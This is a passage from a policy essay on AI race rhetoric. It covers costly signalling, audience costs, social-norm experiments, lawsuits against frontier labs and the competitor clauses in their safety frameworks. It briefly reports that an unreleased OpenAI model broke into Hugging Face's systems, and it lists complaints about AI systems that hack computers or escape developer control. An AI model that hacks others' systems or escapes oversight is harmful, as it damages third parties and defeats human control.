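A lead might even make AI safer. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the country could use part of its lead for safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan relies on China not attacking before the United States gets there, and on an American government that would use its lead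 for safety. Aschenbrenner also gained a financial interest in the argument soon afterwards, when he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

China's apparent lack of interest in racing to AGI could be a sign that deterrence is working. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and a rival that doubted it could keep up might sensibly try something else. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on AGI. That fits the deterrence explanation, but she also pointed to China's strong industry and plentiful data, which would make spreading AI through the economy attractive anyway. In either case, the shortage of chips and money seems to matter more than anything Americans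 have said.

### Did the words move anyone?

Americans have been talking about a race with China since 2017. If China still isn't racing to AGI, as the critics' own evidence suggests, that talk has not yet produced the response they fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* claims more cautiously that China "may feel compelled" to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. This conjecture could still prove right, since governments can take years to change course.

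There is some testimony that American statements have affected the debate inside China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that, in a discussion Sacks attended, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, relayed by someone sceptical of the race story. But the effect is plausible, because a foreign vow to win gives a government's hawks an argument against its moderates.

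Chinese readers may also doubt American offers to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading labs in several countries to slow down or pause together if they could verify one another's compliance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), written by five researchers, responded with suspicion. It noted that Anthropic had filed to go public three days earlier, had made only a vague commitment to slow down itself, and was helping American intelligence agencies. It warned that such appeals could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition".

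The Shanghai researchers drew much of their case from Americans. They cited David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its market position, and Altman's description of the company's approach as "fear-based marketing". Both men were arguing within the United States, but their remarks also gave the researchers reasons to distrust an American offer. The article expresses the views of one university research office and doesn't show how the Chinese government reacted.

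Signs that actions have influenced China are easier to find. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States restricts technology exports, China retaliates, and each side's measures lead to more. The words and the restrictions often came from the same governments, which makes their effects hard to separate. The best test would be a period when the two moved in opposite directions. Something close to this happened when the Trump administration kept vowing to win but loosened some controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Chinese spending and policy followed the change in controls more closely than the speeches, that would suggest actions matter more.

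The clearest sign of a statement moving a rival is the American response to China's 2017 AI plan. People in American technology and defence took notice at once, and companies began citing China as a reason to avoid regulation. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The plan was not the only cause, since the commission was also worried about China's resources and progress, and companies that hoped for contracts were lobbying for the money, but the plan gave those companies a published ambition to cite.

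## Is it better to say it in public or in private?

American companies could cite China's AI plan only because China had published it rather than shared it privately. People at home may also punish a leader for breaking a public promise.

Political scientists call that penalty an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders decide at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who cares little about the dispute would not run that risk for long, so each side learns about the other's resolve, meaning its willingness to endure a conflict rather than give way.

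### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is convincing because an insincere speaker would lose too much by sending it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they do something, such as making a public promise, that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they do something, such as mobilising troops, that uses up resources at the start which they cannot recover whatever they do next.

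The earlier payoff table shows the difference. Suppose again that m, the gain from racing while the rival holds back, is 2, and that the rival will hold back only if it believes the speaker will too. The speaker may be a committed racer, whose cost of racing is 1, or a conditional racer, whose cost is 4.

| What the speaker does | Committed racer | Conditional racer |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to convince the rival, so both race | −1 | −4 |
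| Convinces the rival and keeps the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Convinces the rival and breaks the promise | 1 | −2 |
| Breaks it and pays an audience cost of 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Sinks 3 to convince the rival, then keeps the promise | −3 | −3 |
| Sinks 3 to convince the rival, then races | −2 | −5 |

If breaking a promise carries no penalty, the committed racer gains by lying. An audience cost of 3 removes that gain, because the racer then gets 0 by keeping its word and −2 by breaking it. The rival can therefore believe the promise without knowing which kind of developer made it. Any penalty above 2 would be enough, even for a developer that lost nothing by racing.

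A sunk cost doesn't change what the speaker wants to do afterwards, so a committed racer that had spent the 3 would still race. But it wouldn't choose to spend the 3, because fooling its rival raises its payoff by only 2, from −1 to 1. A conditional racer would spend up to 4, because its payoff can rise from −4 to 0. A rival can therefore tell the two apart by any expense between 2 and 4. For example, a company might pay for safety research and give the results to its competitors.

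The honest developer does better by tying its hands, because it never incurs the penalty. It ends up with 0, compared with −3 if it sinks the cost. In Fearon's model, leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

### When a vow to win becomes a trap

An audience cost can just as easily hold someone to a vow to win. Suppose two conditional racers, each with a cost of 4, have told voters or investors that they will come first, and each loses 3 if it holds back. Mutual restraint now gives each −3 instead of 0, while racing when the other holds back gives −2. Each would therefore race even if it were certain of the other's restraint, so both race and get −4. The vows have turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, while promises to hold back, backed by the same penalty, would turn the earlier prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

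Fearon recognised this danger in crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that, in his theory, the side that visibly locks itself in first prevails, but if both sides do so before learning which is more determined, they can go to war over something neither would otherwise have fought for. In a game of chicken, the aim is to commit first, a tactic Thomas Schelling compared to a driver throwing out the steering wheel.

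A conditional promise binds a company less than an unconditional one. A company that has promised to hold back "if others do" can race and then argue that the others never really held back. The penalty for breaking the promise works only if the audience can tell whether the others held back.

### Do audiences punish broken promises?

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. In experiments within opinion surveys, respondents judged a leader who threatened force and then backed down more harshly than one who had stayed out. This held across a wide range of conditions, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation.

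An audience cost can persuade a rival only if the rival knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, adapted Tomz's design to test this with 1,404 Americans. Participants read about a foreign country that wanted the United States to leave a military base. Its leader either threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, or never made a threat. Those who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own people approved. Before learning how the story ended, those who had read about a threat were 22 to 24 points more likely to expect an attack.

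Whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship made no significant difference. If that carries over to AI, Americans could see Chinese leaders as just as bound by their public statements as American leaders. But the participants were members of the public reading a short story, and a threat may raise fears of attack for reasons unrelated to audience costs.

Surveys may also exaggerate the penalty. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) points out that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in any field, so a story about a leader who breaks his word invites disapproval. Even a real penalty can be too small to deter a broken promise. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager, 2011) notes that Tomz didn't compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. The same comparison matters for AI developers.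 If m were 8 instead of 2, a committed racer that broke its promise would get 4 even after an audience cost of 3.

Snyder and Borghard searched for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders avoid clear commitments and leave themselves room to retreat.
- The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
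- The public cares about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end don't see the threats as the theory assumes.

They found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. One reply is that leaders who would be punished severely for bluffing don't bluff, so the penalty can work without ever appearing in the historical record. That may explain the missing cases, but it doesn't explain why leaders so often choose vague words when clear ones would be more persuasive.

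The first two reasons seem to apply to AI companies. Altman's podcast remark about pacing AI includes no speed or date, so nobody could show that he had gone back on it. Investors may be pleased if a company abandons a promise to slow down and makes money. Employees are more likely to punish the company, especially those who joined or stayed because of what it said about safety.

Most of this research is about threats, while an offer to hold back is a promise of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*. The public punished leaders who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, but it punished leaders more harshly when they threatened to go in and then stayed out. If audiences treat AI companies the same way, a company will find it harder to back out of a vow to win than an offer to hold back.

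### The case for a quiet word

A public demand can also be harder to accept because other people are watching. If an American company publicly calls on a Chinese one to slow down, the Chinese company may seem to be giving in to foreign pressure if it does so, even if it already wanted to. Shuhei Kurizaki made the general argument in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). According to *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), he argued that private diplomacy can work better because going public may impose audience costs on the target and make a peaceful concession harder. The 2026 paper also cites a study of documents from the Berlin Crisis, which found that elites often believed private statements more than public ones.

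Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's own working paper, from the Toulouse School of Economics, adds a different argument about what happens when an attempt at reconciliation fails. In their model, two groups meet again and again. Each is permanently either "normal" or "bad", and neither knows which the other is. A bad group always fights, like a committed racer. A normal group prefers peace if it expects peace, like a conditional racer. Both sides get 1 from peace and 0 from mutual conflict. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets g, which is between 0 and 1, and the opponent gets −ℓ. A normal group therefore chooses peace only if it thinks the other side is at least

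ℓ / (1 + ℓ − g)

likely to do the same. On this scale, the stag hunt used earlier has a g of 0.5 and an ℓ of 1.5, which gives the familiar threshold of 75%.

In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. Before they act, the older member can pay to send a private message of reassurance. The younger member sees whether the older one fought, but gets it wrong with probability ε. That observation is all the younger member remembers on becoming the older member in the next period.

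With private messages, a normal member who remembers a fight sometimes gives something up to reassure the other side. Bad members sometimes imitate this, so the message is only just persuasive. Even so, conflict between normal groups starts less often than it would without messages. Once it starts, messages don't affect how long it lasts. It ends only when someone mistakes an attack for a peaceful act, which takes 1/ε periods on average, where ε is the error rate (20 periods if ε is 5%).

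Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then give each paid message some chance of leaking, along with its outcome. Everyone can see the most recently leaked outcome. They find conditions under which two different equilibria are possible, however small the chance of a leak. In the "peace trap", the first leaked success leads to permanent peace, while in the "conflict trap", the first leaked failure leads to permanent conflict. Even when conflict isn't permanent, a public record of failure can make fighting last longer than 1/ε periods. They conclude that public pledges are better when people can be relied on to respond to one success with lasting trust, and that private channels are generally safer otherwise.

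The evidence is stronger for one trap than for the other. Bad groups never choose peace, so a leaked success proves that both groups are normal. A leaked failure proves much less, because frightened normal groups fight too. The conflict lasts because each side expects the other to treat the failure as final. The finding about longer conflicts relies on reassurance that requires so little sacrifice that even a normal sender offers it and then attacks. This makes it a better argument against pledges that require little sacrifice than against serious offers that a rival might refuse. The model also has no voters or investors who punish a broken promise, so it leaves out the main advantage of speaking publicly.

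Private talks also have a weakness. In Rubinstein's email game, two parties can exchange any number of private confirmations and still fail to act together. A sensible compromise is to negotiate in private and announce the agreement in public. Failed talks then leave no public record, while a successful agreement becomes common knowledge, and anyone who breaks it faces an audience cost.

Antitrust law restricts private agreements between competing companies, but speaking publicly hasn't protected them from lawsuits either. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over what they called an illegal deal to slow down. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argued that the companies had largely coordinated in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling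 for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three replied that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cited the employees' statement from July. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

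### Warnings as evidence in court

Two months later, on 12 November, four nonprofits sued AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court for the opposite reason. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

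The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

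They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or comfort. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its argument from the companies' own leaders. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". The plaintiffs accept these warnings as true, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

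This kind of exposure can make a warning more believable. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment signal good intent only if they reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Legal risk at least discourages insincere warnings, because an executive who doesn't think AI is dangerous has little reason to give opposing lawyers a quotation that could help them shut down the company.

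But a warning is a costly signal only if the speaker expects the risk when giving it. Musk's first quoted warning dates from 2014 and Altman's from 2015, and neither is likely to have expected a lawsuit like this one. The suit can't turn those remarks into costly signals. It can only change how much listeners should learn from warnings made since November. Competitors also share the risk, since the plaintiffs are using Amodei's words against Meta as well as Anthropic. A warning may therefore harm its speaker little more than it harms rivals.

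The same risk could silence sincere speakers. In the earlier example, an expense of 3 separated the two kinds of developer, but an expense of 5 would have deterred both, and their rival would have learned nothing. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model has the same limits: if reassurance is too easy to give, bad groups imitate it, and if it is too hard, nobody gives it. A company's lawyers may already advise its chief executive to stop giving probabilities of disaster. An offer to slow down if others do is especially risky, because subscribers could cite it as evidence of an illegal agreement and the nonprofits could cite it as an admission of danger.

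The lawsuit had not silenced the companies by the end of November. Eighteen days after the nonprofits sued, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI. But calling for limits is legally safer than predicting catastrophe, and the companies may expect to win the case.

Companies that sell shares to the public face pressure in the other direction, because American securities law requires them to disclose important risks. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in a filing on 10 November that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This warning protects Anthropic if investors later claim that nobody warned them, so it is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believe than a warning they had no legal reason to give.

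### Are the warnings good for business?

Some critics think that warnings are profitable. Telling people that a product could end civilisation also tells them that it is very powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Warnings can also lead to rules that established companies can afford and new ones can't. David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" and Altman's description of Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" are versions of this argument. President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why industry leaders would want regulation. If these critics are right, an insincere executive would gain by warning, and rivals should treat the warnings as uninformative or even deceptive.

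The timing of Altman's warning is some evidence against the critics. He wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He had no AI model to sell at the time. But a sincere early warning can still help its author raise money later. Since an executive can both believe a warning and profit from it, the practical question is whether the same executive would keep giving it at a loss.

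A company's admissions reveal more about its sincerity than how alarmed it sounds. A company that was warning only for effect would prefer statements like "AI could destroy humanity," which flatter every AI company. It would admit "our model broke into someone else's computer, and we didn't notice for days" only when it had to, because that makes the company itself look careless. Outsiders could check how often companies disclose such failures before a journalist, victim or regulator does.

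The rules a company supports are also evidence of its motives. An incumbent looking for protection would favour expensive licences for every developer, while a company worried about the most powerful models would accept rules that applied only to the largest companies, including itself. General support for regulation is weak evidence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that when Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a company spokesperson called for policies covering "the entire AI industry – not just one company". A conditional racer would want such policies, and so would an incumbent hoping to burden its competitors.

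The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A pause is better evidence than a speech because it gives rivals time to catch up. But OpenAI was already in court when it paused, so the pause may show only that the company feared the judge. A pause that a company began without legal pressure, and continued while its rivals gained customers, would be much harder to explain as marketing.

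For publicly listed companies, share prices offer another test. If warnings work as advertising, a company's shares should tend to rise relative to its rivals' after it issues a new warning. If they tend to fall and the company keeps issuing warnings, the marketing explanation becomes hard to defend. A rise would be less conclusive, because investors might also reward an honest warning.

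## Does saying that everyone races make racing acceptable?

Even a sincere warning that "everyone is racing" can do harm if other developers take it as permission to race. A developer that hears it learns something about what its rivals will probably do, but may also conclude that racing is normal and that nobody will think badly of one more company for doing it.

A conditional racer, which speeds up only because it expects its rival to race, may slow down again if it gets good evidence that the rival has done so. But losing the fear of disapproval can change what the company prefers. In the stag hunt used earlier, racing lowers a company's payoff by 4, and being the only one to race raises it by 2. Suppose 2.5 of the 4 comes from disapproval, for example from staff who would resign. If the remark removes that disapproval, racing lowers the payoff by only 1.5. That is less than the gain of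 2, so the company is now a committed racer, and reassurance about its rival no longer helps.

### Renaming the same game

Psychologists and economists have tested whether a game's name affects how people play by changing the name and keeping the payoffs the same. In the best-known study, *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), Stanford undergraduates played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told half the students that it was called the Wall Street Game and the other half that it was called the Community Game. In the first round, about one-third of the Wall Street players cooperated, compared with about two-thirds of the Community players, and a gap remained over the game as a whole.

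People who knew the students had picked those they thought most likely to cooperate or defect. Their picks had no predictive value, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A second experiment, in Hebrew with Israeli pilots, gave similar results.

The name might have made players want to cooperate, or it might only have made them expect their partners to cooperate. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) separated these explanations in *Social Framing Effects* by comparing how people played under the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game". When both players in a prisoner's dilemma choose at once, each has to guess what the other will do. When they take turns, the second player already knows the first player's choice, so the name can affect the second player only by changing what he or she wants. Players cooperated more under the "Community" name when they chose at once, but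 the difference disappeared when they took turns or when only one of them had a choice to make.

Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, looked for the same effect in dictator games, where one person divides money and the other has no say, so the divider has no behaviour to predict. The labels made no difference to how much people gave.

Later experiments have not always reproduced the original effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed significantly more to their group when the experimenters called the game "Wall Street" than when they called it "Community". The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about each other. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold and colleagues (2023) found mixed results for the effect of the game's name, but players'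 beliefs about others and concern for others predicted how much they contributed.

So expectations have a more reliable effect than labels do, and a label can create the opposite of the expectation the speaker intended. "Race" may be especially unpredictable, since an engineer might associate it with recklessness and an investor with winning. These experiments also involved individuals playing for small sums, whereas an AI company has lawyers and a board who will focus on the payoffs rather than the game's name.

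### People who cooperate if others do

Expectations matter because many people cooperate only when others do. *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured how many, using 44 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens. A token earned 1 for a student who kept it, or 0.4 for every group member if it went into a shared project. Each student would earn 20 if all four kept everything and 32 if all four contributed everything, but any one of them could then earn even more by contributing nothing.

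Each student stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Half gave more as the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others did, and another 14% gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then less as it rose further.

These conditional cooperators resemble conditional racers but have a different motive. A conditional racer holds back with a trustworthy rival out of self-interest. In this game, students always earned the most by keeping their tokens, so those who matched the others gave up money, presumably because they thought it was fair. The claim that everyone else is racing removes this fairness reason for restraint as well as the practical one.

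A group like this can stop cooperating even after a promising start. Suppose seven people in ten contribute whatever the group averaged in the previous round and three contribute nothing. If the group begins by expecting an average of 15 tokens, it contributes an average of 10.5 in the first round, 7.4 in the second, and 3.6 by the fourth. If it begins by expecting 5, the average falls to 1.2 by the fourth round. Hopeful language can raise the starting point, but it can't stop the decline while some members give nothing and go unpunished.

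People also behave this way when more money is at stake. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied a television game show in which pairs of contestants chose whether to share their winnings or try to take everything. Contestants cooperated more with opponents whose observable traits predicted cooperation, and those who looked uncooperative did worse because others avoided cooperating with them. An AI company that keeps explaining why it has to race could also get a reputation for being uncooperative.

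### When common means acceptable

In these games, what others did affected a player's earnings. Theft from a national park is a better test of whether people treat others' behavior as permission, because a thief's reward doesn't depend on whether other visitors steal.

*Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues placed secretly marked pieces of petrified wood along paths in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park. Over five weekends, they varied the signs at the entrance to each path. When the sign began, "Many past visitors have removed petrified wood from the park", visitors stole 7.9% of the marked pieces, compared with 2.9% when there was no sign and 1.7% when the sign was simply a request not to take any.

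The first sign described what people do, which psychologists call a descriptive norm. The request conveyed what people approve of, which they call an injunctive norm. In an article reproduced in Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, Cialdini concluded that when bad conduct is common, pointing this out is "a serious error".

Permission is only one possible explanation. Cialdini also described a scrupulously honest visitor who read about the thefts and whispered to her fiancé that they had better take their piece now. She seems to have worried that the wood would run out, which is closer to the fear of falling behind in a race.

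Whether people imitate a bad example depends on what else they can see. For *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren put handbills on car windscreens in a parking garage and watched what drivers did with them. Some drivers had just seen a stranger drop litter, while others had seen a stranger walk past without littering.

| Garage | Drivers who littered after a stranger walked past | Drivers who littered after a stranger dropped litter |
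|---|---|---|
| Already littered | 32% | 54% |
| Clean | 14% | 6% |

In the clean garage, the stranger's litter reminded drivers that almost nobody else had littered. News that an AI company had abandoned a slowdown might likewise make its rivals more likely to hold back if most of them were still doing so, and less likely if most were racing.

*The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993) found that reminders of disapproval were more reliable, reducing littering in both clean and littered places.

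A park can sometimes avoid the problem by giving visitors a more accurate picture. Although thieves take about 12 tons of wood a year, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* found a theft rate of only 2.1% without any special measures, so a sign could truthfully say that nearly everyone leaves the wood alone. No one could truthfully say that nearly every frontier AI company is refraining from racing. But when the companies' leaders and employees say that everyone is racing, they can truthfully add that many of the people involved disapprove of it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did roughly that when they described the competitive pressure and asked for help in slowing down.

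### Competitor clauses

Some AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, include an exception if others race. This makes a company's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a company commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't put the necessary controls in place.

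OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason for having the clause is that such a system would increase the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its requirements, on three conditions:

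- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. The new version may not include the competitor clause. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

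Anthropic has had a competitor clause since 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) traces how it has changed. The company originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor on the way to causing a catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and made the dependence on what rivals do central to the policy.

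Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company will keep its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, but it says of its more ambitious recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

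An appendix says when Anthropic will delay its work anyway. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost. In other cases, including a close race against a careless rival, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

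Google DeepMind took a similar position before Anthropic's revision. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other organisations did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in 2026 that the heads of both companies had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

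OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses start from opposite assumptions:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safeguards that match the danger | Safeguards the company thinks it can manage alone |
| Evidence that changes it | A rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safety measures |
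| Result | OpenAI may weaken its safeguards | Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, with a delay if necessary |
| If the evidence is unclear | Safeguards stay in place | No commitment to delay |

The last row matters most, since companies rarely know exactly what their rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's clause, not knowing what a rival is doing doesn't justify relaxing, whereas under Anthropic's it leaves the company free to continue. In the terms used here, OpenAI has prepared an excuse, while Anthropic has combined an excuse with an offer.

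### Do the clauses make defection respectable?

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new framework objected to its competitor clause. One worry is that a company could satisfy every condition and still add to the danger. Suppose a rival's reckless release raises the chance of a disaster to 10%, and OpenAI calculates that weakening its own safeguards would add half a percentage point. It might reasonably consider that increase too small to matter. If five companies reason this way, the chance rises to 12.5%, even though each was right about its own contribution. The promise to stay "more protective" than the other developer does little to prevent this, because a company's safeguards can be better than a very careless rival's and still be inadequate.

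Anthropic's revision also sets an example for other companies. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, many modeled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund feared that some would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new transparency measures, including regular risk reports that explain why the company decided to go ahead.

News coverage made the permission more prominent than the conditions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* dropped the "if" and said a pause was pointless because "everybody else" was blazing ahead. That made it a statement about what everyone does, much like the sign about past visitors in the Petrified Forest.

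Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave the fullest reply in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that he did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long on its own. If so, the choice was to admit this early or to abandon the promise when it became inconvenient. He thought a last-minute reversal would send rivals a much worse signal, because they would learn that companies drop safety commitments as soon as they become hard to keep.

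Karnofsky also argued that the old promise made it harder to be honest about danger. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it might have to stop work. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. This argument deserves weight because a company that must pause whenever it admits a danger has a motive not to find one. But Karnofsky was defending a change he had spent a year promoting, and outsiders can't check how strong the pressure was.

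Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company wouldn't follow. They also pointed out that the promise Anthropic gave up had made deploying a dangerous model more damaging to its reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a convincing signal that it took the risks seriously. A report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to cause as much alarm as a pause.

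The argument for candour depends on the prediction that companies won't keep such promises, and an event six months later counts somewhat against it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after finding that Astra might be critically dangerous. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's framework had committed it to pausing at that level, and it had never before paused any development for safety reasons. Two weeks is too short to refute Karnofsky, who was talking about significant slowdowns. The pause also came after another unreleased OpenAI model had embarrassed the company by breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Still, the pause suggests that a written threshold can influence a company during a race.

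A candid clause could also lead regulators either to dismiss the companies' recommendations as empty talk, since the companies won't follow them alone, or to conclude that voluntary action has failed and legislation is needed. Karnofsky thought there was truth in both views. Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic's main problem is that it can't act alone, it should campaign harder for regulation than it had by March 2026. A company that cites its rivals' conduct as a reason to continue, but does little to change the rules for everyone, is using the race mainly as an excuse.

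Karnofsky's view of those rivals is a problem for Anthropic's offer. He wrote that some companies close behind the leaders would see another's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", which makes them committed racers. If even one of them is about to build a highly capable model without strong safety measures, the condition that all relevant competitors have such measures will never be met, so Anthropic will never have to match anyone. Anthropic could instead promise to match any two named competitors, with an outside evaluator judging whether they had met the standard. That promise would cover less of the industry but would give those two companies a reason to go first.

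## What happened when governments admitted an arms race?

Long before AI companies existed, governments were offering to slow their arms buildups if their rivals did the same. For more than a century, leaders have said publicly that both sides were building too many weapons, and historians can now compare those statements with what the same leaders wrote privately.

The earliest admissions came with no commitment to limit arms. In 1898 the Russian emperor called for a peace conference, which met at The Hague the following year. Its delegates resolved that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable". A second conference in 1907 noted that spending had risen in almost every country since the first, and asked governments to study the question again. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Charles Evans Hughes, then the US secretary of state, said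 the race had gone on "wholly unaffected by these futile suggestions" until it ended in the First World War.

### Churchill's naval holiday

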